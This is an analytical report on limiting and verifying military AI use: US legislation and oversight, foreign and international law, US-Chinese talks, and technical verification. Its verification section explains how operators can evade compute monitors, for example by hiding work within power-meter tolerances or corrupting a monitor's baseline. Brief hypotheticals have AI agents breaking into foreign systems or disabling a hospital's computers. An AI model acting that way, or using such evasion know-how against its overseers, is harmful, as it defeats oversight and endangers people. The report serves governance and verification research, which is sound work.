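Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and members attach many measures to it that would not pass alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 in June 2026, by 18 votes to 9 according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The rules on military AI in that version come largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted them into its draft. In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

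The bill would turn much of the directive into law and specify in more detail what human judgment requires. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" to Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot.

| Senate provision | What it would make harder | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control | Fielding weapons that nobody can recall | How long an operator needs to judge a target |
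| The department keeps records of target selection data and logic | Concealing why a weapon struck | Which outsiders may read the records |
| A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Hiding a pattern of errors | Deliberate misuse, in which the system works as intended |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Automating a nuclear launch | AI that selects nuclear targets or advises the president |
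| The review process becomes law | Abolishing the review by memorandum | Whether the waiver survives |

The rule on records could be the most useful for detecting a breach. The testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Senate committee is therefore giving more work to an office that the administration wants to shrink.

Accounts of the bill's surveillance limits differ. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. As worded, this is broader than OpenAI's contract, which covers only US persons and nationals. The Arms Control Association describes the protections as less specific than those in the rival bills by other Democratic senators. Both accounts can be right, because a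 broadly worded ban can still leave its exceptions or main terms to the department's lawyers. They could read "tracking" and "monitoring" as narrowly as Brad Carson did when he tested OpenAI's contract. A more specific text, such as one that named the analysis of bought location data, would leave less room for such readings.

The House left more to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the House committee's text requires the department to update its own policy on autonomous weapons within a year. The policy must preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force. Those procedures would help an investigator find the person responsible for a bad strike, but the department would still write the standard that person has to meet. The House bill also sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.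 MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee added a framework for deploying AI models faster.

The FY 2027 defence policy bill had no final text by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version because of Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This also delayed the AI limits, most of which Democrats had written. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain on 17 November. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it lapses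 and the new Congress has to start again.

The Pentagon acted on a part of the Senate bill it liked without waiting for Congress to pass it. The bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and Hegseth announced one on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Even when Congress legislates, its rules can miss the most dangerous cases. The act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The most powerful models may have far fewer users, and some coup scenarios depend on a small group having exclusive access to them.

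### What Congress can find out

Legislators depend heavily on officials for information. In October 2025 Hegseth and his deputy ordered nearly all Pentagon staff, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to get approval from a central office before dealing with Congress. The memo, described in CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*, exempts the inspector general. Winkie, in *Hegseth clamps down on military communications with Congress*, adds that the general counsel and the comptroller are also exempt and that troops keep their whistleblower protections. He thinks the order was probably meant to stop the services from lobbying Congress against the secretary's budget. That aim is legitimate, but the procedure would also delay an officer who wanted to warn a committee about an AI system.

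On 20 November 2026 Trump extended this kind of control to companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that every federal contractor and subcontractor must now consult the administration about requests from Congress and withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that do not comply may lose their contracts and be suspended from future federal work. Earlier that week the White House counsel had told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

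The order could close off one of the few outside sources of information on how the military uses AI. OpenAI runs its model itself under its Pentagon agreement, so a committee might be able to use the company's records to check whether the department has kept to the limits. But the company now has to consult the government, whose conduct the committee is examining, before it answers the committee. It risks its federal business if it hands over everything, and risks being held in contempt of Congress if it refuses a subpoena.

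The White House argues that legislators have harassed private companies to obtain confidential deliberations. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, and a contractor may well hold documents that deserve it. But a supplier's records of how often a filter blocked a request are not advice to the president, so a claim of privilege over them would be weak. The government could still delay their release. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, and he did not testify until June 2021.

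Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, by wide margins according to Legal 500, and they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. Control will mainly let them issue subpoenas, call hearings and decide what reaches a vote. In the dispute with Anthropic, Congress did not follow up after Hegseth gave an incomplete explanation of the supply chain designation, and a committee under new leadership could do so. Passing new limits will be much harder, because Trump can veto a bill and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

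Congress can refuse money without overriding a veto. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a milder version in the Senate bill, which restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The section headings of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) include two limits on travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael's post. Withholding money works less well against misuse of software than against a missile that hasn't been built, because a new search on an existing model costs almost nothing and has no budget line.

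Officials have also used other money to get around funding bans. In 1984 the US Congress barred intelligence and defence spending to support rebels in Nicaragua. National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied with foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran, until the scheme became public in late 1986.

Congress's control also depends on how it grants the money. Agencies have to request appropriations each year, which gives legislators a regular chance to attach conditions. The administration instead wants $350 billion through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the money for government-owned AI infrastructure in that request. If the outgoing majority grants this money before January, the new majority will have less control over how the Pentagon spends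 it.

### Youngstown and the limits of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of the country's steel mills, because he feared that a strike would cut off weapons for the troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he returned the mills. American courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in his separate opinion. It sorts a president's actions by what Congress has said about them:

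- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and a court will stop him only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- If Congress has said nothing, the president and Congress may both have some authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances.
- If the action goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

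Jackson thought the seizure went against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had considered giving presidents the power to make such seizures but had chosen other ways of handling strikes.

Under the test, the Senate bill would weaken a president's legal case for dropping the requirement of human judgment. Existing statutes make the department report to Congress on autonomous weapons, but apparently none of them requires human judgment. A president who dropped the requirement now would therefore be acting where Congress has been silent, and he would probably win. If the bill became law, the same order would contradict a statute. His lawyers would argue that the commander-in-chief alone decides how to fight, and Congress could reply that the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. The Supreme Court has very rarely upheld a president who defied a statute on foreign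 affairs, though it did so in 2015 in a case about passports and the status of Jerusalem. Congress would not be certain to win, because choosing targets in battle is closer to the core of military command than seizing a steel mill in Ohio.

If Congress drops the AI provisions, government lawyers may reverse the 1947 argument and say that Congress considered such limits and decided against them. Courts usually give little weight to failed bills, but the lawyers could still make the argument.

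Truman lost quickly because the steel companies knew at once what he had taken and could pay lawyers. Other security cases have taken much longer. President Bush set up military commissions to try terrorism suspects in November 2001, and the Supreme Court did not hold them unlawful until June 2006. Courts may never rule on secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by 5 votes to 4 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that interception of their communications was "certainly impending". The majority held that a reasonable likelihood was not enough. People secretly given loyalty scores by an AI model would have the same difficulty showing that they had been affected.

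Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, but the two Anthropic rulings show that it is hard to predict how much they will defer, even in disputes over the same events.

Personal penalties are uncertain too. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents full immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Subordinates who carry out an illegal order have no such immunity, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes.

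### Germany and China

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has more control over armed force than most parliaments. Since a 1994 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, the German government has needed the Bundestag's consent to send troops into armed operations abroad, whereas a British government can legally go to war without a parliamentary vote. The Bundestag's budget committee also votes on defence contracts worth more than €25 million. Soldiers can complain to a parliamentary commissioner without going through their superiors.

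In a parliamentary system the governing parties usually hold the majority and have little wish to embarrass their own ministers. Germany partly solves this by letting a quarter of the defence committee's members force an inquiry. In the American Congress, the minority party generally cannot issue a subpoena on its own.

Germany's Constitutional Court has also set limits that bear directly on AI. In 2023 it struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police combine and analyse large amounts of personal data automatically, because the rules required too little justification. Hesse was already using software from the American company Palantir. In 2020 the court held that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German foreign intelligence service. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's surveillance limit would have protected these foreigners.

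The German system has gaps as well. The Bundestag approves a mission, its area and the number of troops, so a new use of AI within an approved mission needs no separate vote. The court can also take years to rule. In 2003 the government let German crews fly on surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war without asking parliament, and the court ruled only in 2008 that the government should have asked.

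China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The courts work under the party's leadership, and no independent parliament or press can investigate the military. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese officials say the law also protects people's rights and does not oblige companies to break foreign laws. A Chinese developer might still bargain quietly or delay, but it could not challenge the government in an independent court, as Anthropic did.

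The party does enforce discipline. Since 2023 it has expelled two former defence ministers and removed several members of the commission, mostly over alleged corruption. If Xi wanted a limit on military AI, a general who ignored it might face a harsher penalty than any American inspector could recommend. But no institution could hold Xi to a limit he no longer wanted. The party controls the military firmly, but this is not civilian control in the full sense, because its leaders do not answer to independent courts or voters. A foreign government that negotiates a limit with China has to rely on those leaders continuing to want it, and can't expect a Chinese court, inquiry or newspaper to reveal a breach.

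## International limits on military AI and their exemptions

A government that cannot count on another country's courts or newspapers to reveal a breach can still ask that country for a written commitment. Such commitments on military AI are weak so far. The treaties that bind armed forces are general and mostly predate AI, while the texts that name AI either exclude armed forces or are not legally binding.

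### Binding law that predates AI

The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so an army that uses them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The core of these rules is customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed a treaty.

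The rules govern attacks and their effects. They do not require a human to choose each target, so a commander who sends 40 drones over a valley she has studied may well comply with them. They also barely cover surveillance, because recording a population's phone calls is not an attack.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to requiring a check before a weapon is used. A party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited". More than 170 states have accepted this duty, including Britain, China and Russia, but not the United States, Israel or India. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy, so it did not breach Article 36 when it generally limited legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to ten days.

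Even among the parties, each state reviews its own weapons, no outside body checks the result, and no state has to publish it. A ministry can also avoid the duty to review by not classifying a system as a weapon. Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve may well be a "means or method of warfare", but a ministry that calls it an office tool might never submit it for legal review.

### Declarations and summits

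In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is not legally binding, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. For example, endorsing states should ensure that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" military AI with serious consequences, but each state decides what is appropriate.

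The February version also called for states to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. The final version, from November 2023, omitted this. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, according to the American summary, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the omitted sentence because it doesn't rule out using AI to inform the decision, for example by warning a president of incoming missiles. The statement also isn't a treaty, and Biden's successor could have dropped it without notice.

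Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which restored the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Support fell as the texts became more specific, though the change of administration in Washington probably explains part of this.

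Such texts can still be useful, because an official who objects to a system can cite something the government endorsed, and states can reuse the wording in a later treaty. But they do little to restrain a government that has changed its mind.

### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties have discussed a protocol on autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The mandate therefore left open whether any rules the experts drafted would be binding.

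The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft discussed in March, as quoted by ThePrint, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text and hoped to start at the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that Brazil and six others formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Diplomats cited in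 InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said that Russian objections to the procedural rules had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Delegates then argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for two more years. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the parties now had a mandate "to elaborate within two years". This goes beyond formulating elements but stops short of negotiating a treaty. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

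American officials have long argued that existing law is sufficient, and that autonomy can make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. If they are right about precision, a complete ban could lead to more civilian deaths. That risk is a much better reason to write the rules carefully than to keep them voluntary.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for an instrument. No single government could block the text outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of the earlier treaties. A treaty can still influence states that don't join it. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991, although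 the ban did not bind it. However, it could manage without those mines, and it may not believe it can manage without autonomous drones.

### National security exemptions

The most detailed binding rules on AI come from Europe, and they do not cover military uses. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity uses them. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, excludes national defence in Article 3 of its AI convention. The same article lets each party decide whether to cover national security. A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the country's democratic institutions.

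Suppose that in 2028, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a French company sells airports an AI system that searches camera footage for people on a watch list. The Act lets an airport act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The company must also manage the system's risks and design it to keep logs.

A defence ministry buys the same software, installs it on drones abroad and uses the matches to choose whom to strike. The AI Act does not apply to this use, so the Act no longer requires two people to confirm a match, even though a false match can now kill someone. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, confirm that a civilian system used for military purposes "with or without modification" falls outside it. The company still has duties under the Act for the version it sells to airports, but not for a separate version built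 exclusively for the ministry.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence. The draft rules on autonomous weapons negotiated in Geneva might not apply either if an officer approves each strike, even after reviewing it for only five seconds. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify how many people must check a target's identity.

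If police borrow the ministry's version to find suspects in a crowd at home, the AI Act applies again, including its restrictions on live facial recognition. If a security service scans the same crowd and describes this as protecting national security, the Act does not apply. The result depends on the purpose the state declares and on whether a court can question it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security when they made telecoms companies hand over data. A court might reason similarly about AI, but the Act's wording about the type of entity seems designed to prevent that.

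### Whether the exemptions are justified

The legal case for the European exemptions is solid. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and the Council of Europe's founding statute has excluded national defence from the organisation's scope since 1949. AI's growing importance did not give either organisation authority over military policy. Governments might also have refused to sign without an exemption, which would have left police, hospitals and employers with no common rules.

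The same governments can still regulate military AI together in another forum. The AI Act's recitals describe public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. But international law lacks specific rules on military AI, and more than a decade of talks in Geneva has produced no binding ones. Although each exemption is reasonable on its own, together they leave military AI to a negotiation that a few military powers can block.

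Secrecy is a weaker justification for an exemption this broad, because governments can apply a rule without publishing how they do so. A ministry can't publish how a targeting system recognises tanks, since an enemy could use the details to disguise them. The AI Act already has a non-public section of its database for high-risk systems used by police and border authorities, open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. A similar arrangement for military systems would carry more risk, because more officials would know the secrets, but that is a reason to limit access rather than drop the rule.

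Self-defence is a more serious argument for exemptions. A country facing invasion may not survive if it accepts a restriction that the invader ignores, and drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links may decide battles. Opponents of exemptions can reply that the law of armed conflict binds the defender as much as the aggressor, and that states renounced chemical and biological weapons without an exception for self-defence. Those precedents give only partial support, because the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and the major powers had other weapons to rely on when they accepted the bans.

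The self-defence argument also justifies much less than the exemptions allow. It is strong for a gun that shoots down missiles and weak for a system that scores citizens' loyalty, yet "national security" can cover both. Critics are therefore right that the rules exempt some of the most dangerous uses. Defenders can answer that human rights law still applies, but its protection can come late. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated privacy, in a case brought after a leak in 2013. Exemptions that covered only particular military uses, rather than everything a security service does, would satisfy most of the self-defence argument and leave fewer of these gaps.

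### Reservations, vague terms and withdrawal

A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a declaration that it rejects a provision or accepts it only on its own reading. When the United States joined the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them against military targets among civilians if it judged that this would cause fewer casualties than other weapons. Several European states objected, but the reservation remains. A future protocol on autonomous weapons could prompt a similar reservation, since the United States already argues that autonomy in weapons can reduce harm to civilians. The protocol could forbid reservations, as the landmine treaty does, but some governments might then refuse to join. Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government could also remain in the convention without joining the new protocol.

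A state does not need a reservation to avoid a limit whose terms are vague or narrow. In 2018 China supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its definition required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone with an off switch would not meet that definition, even if nobody ever used the switch. The phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" in the Geneva draft is vague in the same way as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Negotiators choose such wording partly because it lets governments that disagree sign the same text.

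Most arms treaties also let a state leave.

| Treaty | Notice required | If the state is at war when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | One year | Bound until the conflict ends |
| CCW and its protocols | One year | Bound until the conflict ends |
| Landmine ban of 1997 | Six months | Bound until the conflict ends |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months, with reasons | Free to leave |
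| Council of Europe's AI convention | About three months | Free to leave, though it never covered defence |

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia. They could leave lawfully because they were at peace. The treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Other parties objected, as the treaty has no provision for suspension. Barring withdrawal during war keeps a state bound when it most wants to leave, but it also gives a state that expects a war a reason to leave early. In an AI treaty, a notice period would protect the other parties only if the treaty restricted development as well as use.

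### The US-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Chinese account, reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the two sides presented their views on risks and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Two years later, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

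In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. The US trade representative said export controls were not on the agenda for AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and their governments published almost identical texts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to meet again in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but none of these commitments restricts military use of AI.

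On 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

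Bessent's wording, as given in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains at least two different limits. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". If a drone chooses and destroys a single truck, the first wording requires a human to take part in that decision. Under the other two, a general's approval of the whole offensive that morning may be enough, and an attack on one truck may not count as major.

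The two governments have not put the understanding in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. The understanding may still sincerely express what both leaders want, but if either country later fields a weapon that the other thinks is forbidden, they have no agreed text to consult.

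The incident channel could become more concrete, but it also needs details that the governments have not published. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government informs the other. He expects the channel to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems without authorisation.

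A channel like this could prevent an accidental war. If an American agent disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. It would be less useful for enforcing a limit, because a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call.

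## Verifying that a military or security body complies

Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps to a limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on it. Trump and Xi may have agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions, but neither gained a way to check whether the other complies. The dialogue and incident channel from their September summit come with no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

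Since 2023 researchers have made real progress on counting AI chips and detecting secret training, but much less on checking how an army or intelligence service uses a model it already has. Anthropic's two restrictions, OpenAI's contract and the Shenzhen understanding all concern this kind of use.

### Computing power, training and use

Inspectors may want to know how much computing power a party has, which models it trains, or how it uses finished models. Computing power is the easiest to check because chips take up space and draw electricity. Training a leading model is harder to observe but still noticeable, since it keeps thousands of chips busy for months.

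Using a model can take very little computing power by comparison. The military command that wanted a loyalty score for each of five million phone owners would need a model to read 10 billion tokens (fragments of words), assuming 2,000 tokens of location history per person. If one server with eight chips could process 20,000 tokens a second, it would finish in under six days.

A forbidden request also looks like a permitted one from outside, because the same chips run the same weights and draw about the same power. The two differ only in the content of the request and what people do with the answer. Compliance with a rule on human judgment is even harder to verify, because part of what the rule requires happens in an officer's head. A log can show that she approved a target after five seconds, but not whether she thought about it.

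Early research concentrated on training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep records to show inspectors which training run produced it. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compared ten methods for finding unauthorised training and data centres, and grouped them by whether they need little or no access, the suspected state's permission, or rules for the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions did not exist yet, but that physical inspections could often take their place.

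*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account so far. It divides verification into four tasks: checking that declared work ran as claimed, that the declared models and data have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no secret data centres exist. Inspectors need to do all four well, because a party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest.

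Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The researchers cover military limits, such as a ban on training frontier models on weapons data, but warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. An eight-chip server is far below their threshold.

### Finding chips and data centres

Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips and their main components, so governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Starting from that count, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further searching. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data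 centres that Epoch AI had located held only 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large data centres.

Large data centres are easier to find by satellite than small ones. A data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 H100s, its cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying buildings in satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records are also less useful for small sites, because a 100-kilowatt site is hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

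The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Armed forces could hide one more easily than companies could, because they have closed bases, their own generators and a lawful reason for secrecy.

### Random inspections

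Inspectors who know where the sites are may still be unable to visit them all. Suppose a military declares 100 computing sites and hides a breach at 2 of them. If inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance that they miss both is

80/100 × 79/99 ≈ 0.64

so they find at least one with a probability of 36 per cent. With 50 visits the probability is 75 per cent, and it takes 78 visits to reach 95 per cent.

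These figures assume that inspectors recognise any breach they encounter, which was a fair assumption for missiles. If inspectors notice a misused model only half the times they encounter one, they have a 19 per cent chance of finding the breach in 20 visits.

Even a 36 per cent chance of detection could deter a military that expects a heavy penalty. In the simple model of obedience, where the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain, the penalty would need to be about 2.8 times the gain. Inspecting a new random selection of 20 sites each year would raise the chance of detection to 74 per cent over three years, if the breach stays at the same site. But software can move, so a ministry with a day's notice could transfer the work to a site that the inspectors have just left.

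### Sensors on the power supply

Inspectors could leave equipment behind to watch the site between visits. A meter that the operator cannot tamper with seems promising, because every computation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work such a meter can rule out. The total energy a machine uses over a period is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

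where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the average energy that each kind costs, and E₀ is everything else, such as cooling. The inspectors see only E. The operator controls the rest, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage.

Suppose the operator declares 100 operations, each of which could legitimately use between 1 and 1.4 units of energy. The inspectors have to accept any total up to 140 units. If the declared operations actually use 1 unit each, the operator has 40 units left, enough to run 80 hidden operations at 0.5 units each without raising suspicion.

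Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to evade the meter could hide at least 41 per cent. The upper bound fell to about 6 per cent under the strictest additional conditions, which include letting inspectors rerun the declared work. That is still the work of about 600 chips in a data centre with 10,000.

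Sensors are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against operators who disguise their work. Several researchers have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. Their method usually recognised disguised training, but caught the hardest disguise only 43 per cent of the time. The operator could also forge the readings, because they pass through software it controls.

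Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cable. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tested four ways of disguising training. The most effective mixed small training updates into ordinary use, and their detector caught it in 48 to 88 per cent of cases. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power at each update raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

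*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. On one chip, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. But inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator can corrupt the recording. Adding about a minute and a half of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss all training disguised in one particular way. The monitor also raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

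These results are good for a treaty that bans secret training, but they don't show whether an army obeys a limit on use. An army that runs a finished model on forbidden tasks isn't training anything, and its chips' activity would match the recordings of permitted work.

### Rare breaches and false alarms

Telling permitted use from forbidden use requires reading the requests made to the AI. A large military may make too many for people to read, so inspectors would probably use a classifier, a program that sorts requests as permitted or forbidden.

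Suppose 10 of 10,000 workloads are forbidden, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden workloads but wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 forbidden workloads and about 100 permitted ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged workloads will be real breaches.

An inspectorate could handle 109 cases, but about 100 of them are legitimate military secrets that outsiders would have to examine to find the real breaches. A ministry caught in a real breach could also plausibly claim that it was another false alarm, since most of the flagged cases are. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave about ten cases, nine of them real. But two classifiers trained on similar examples would probably make many of the same mistakes.

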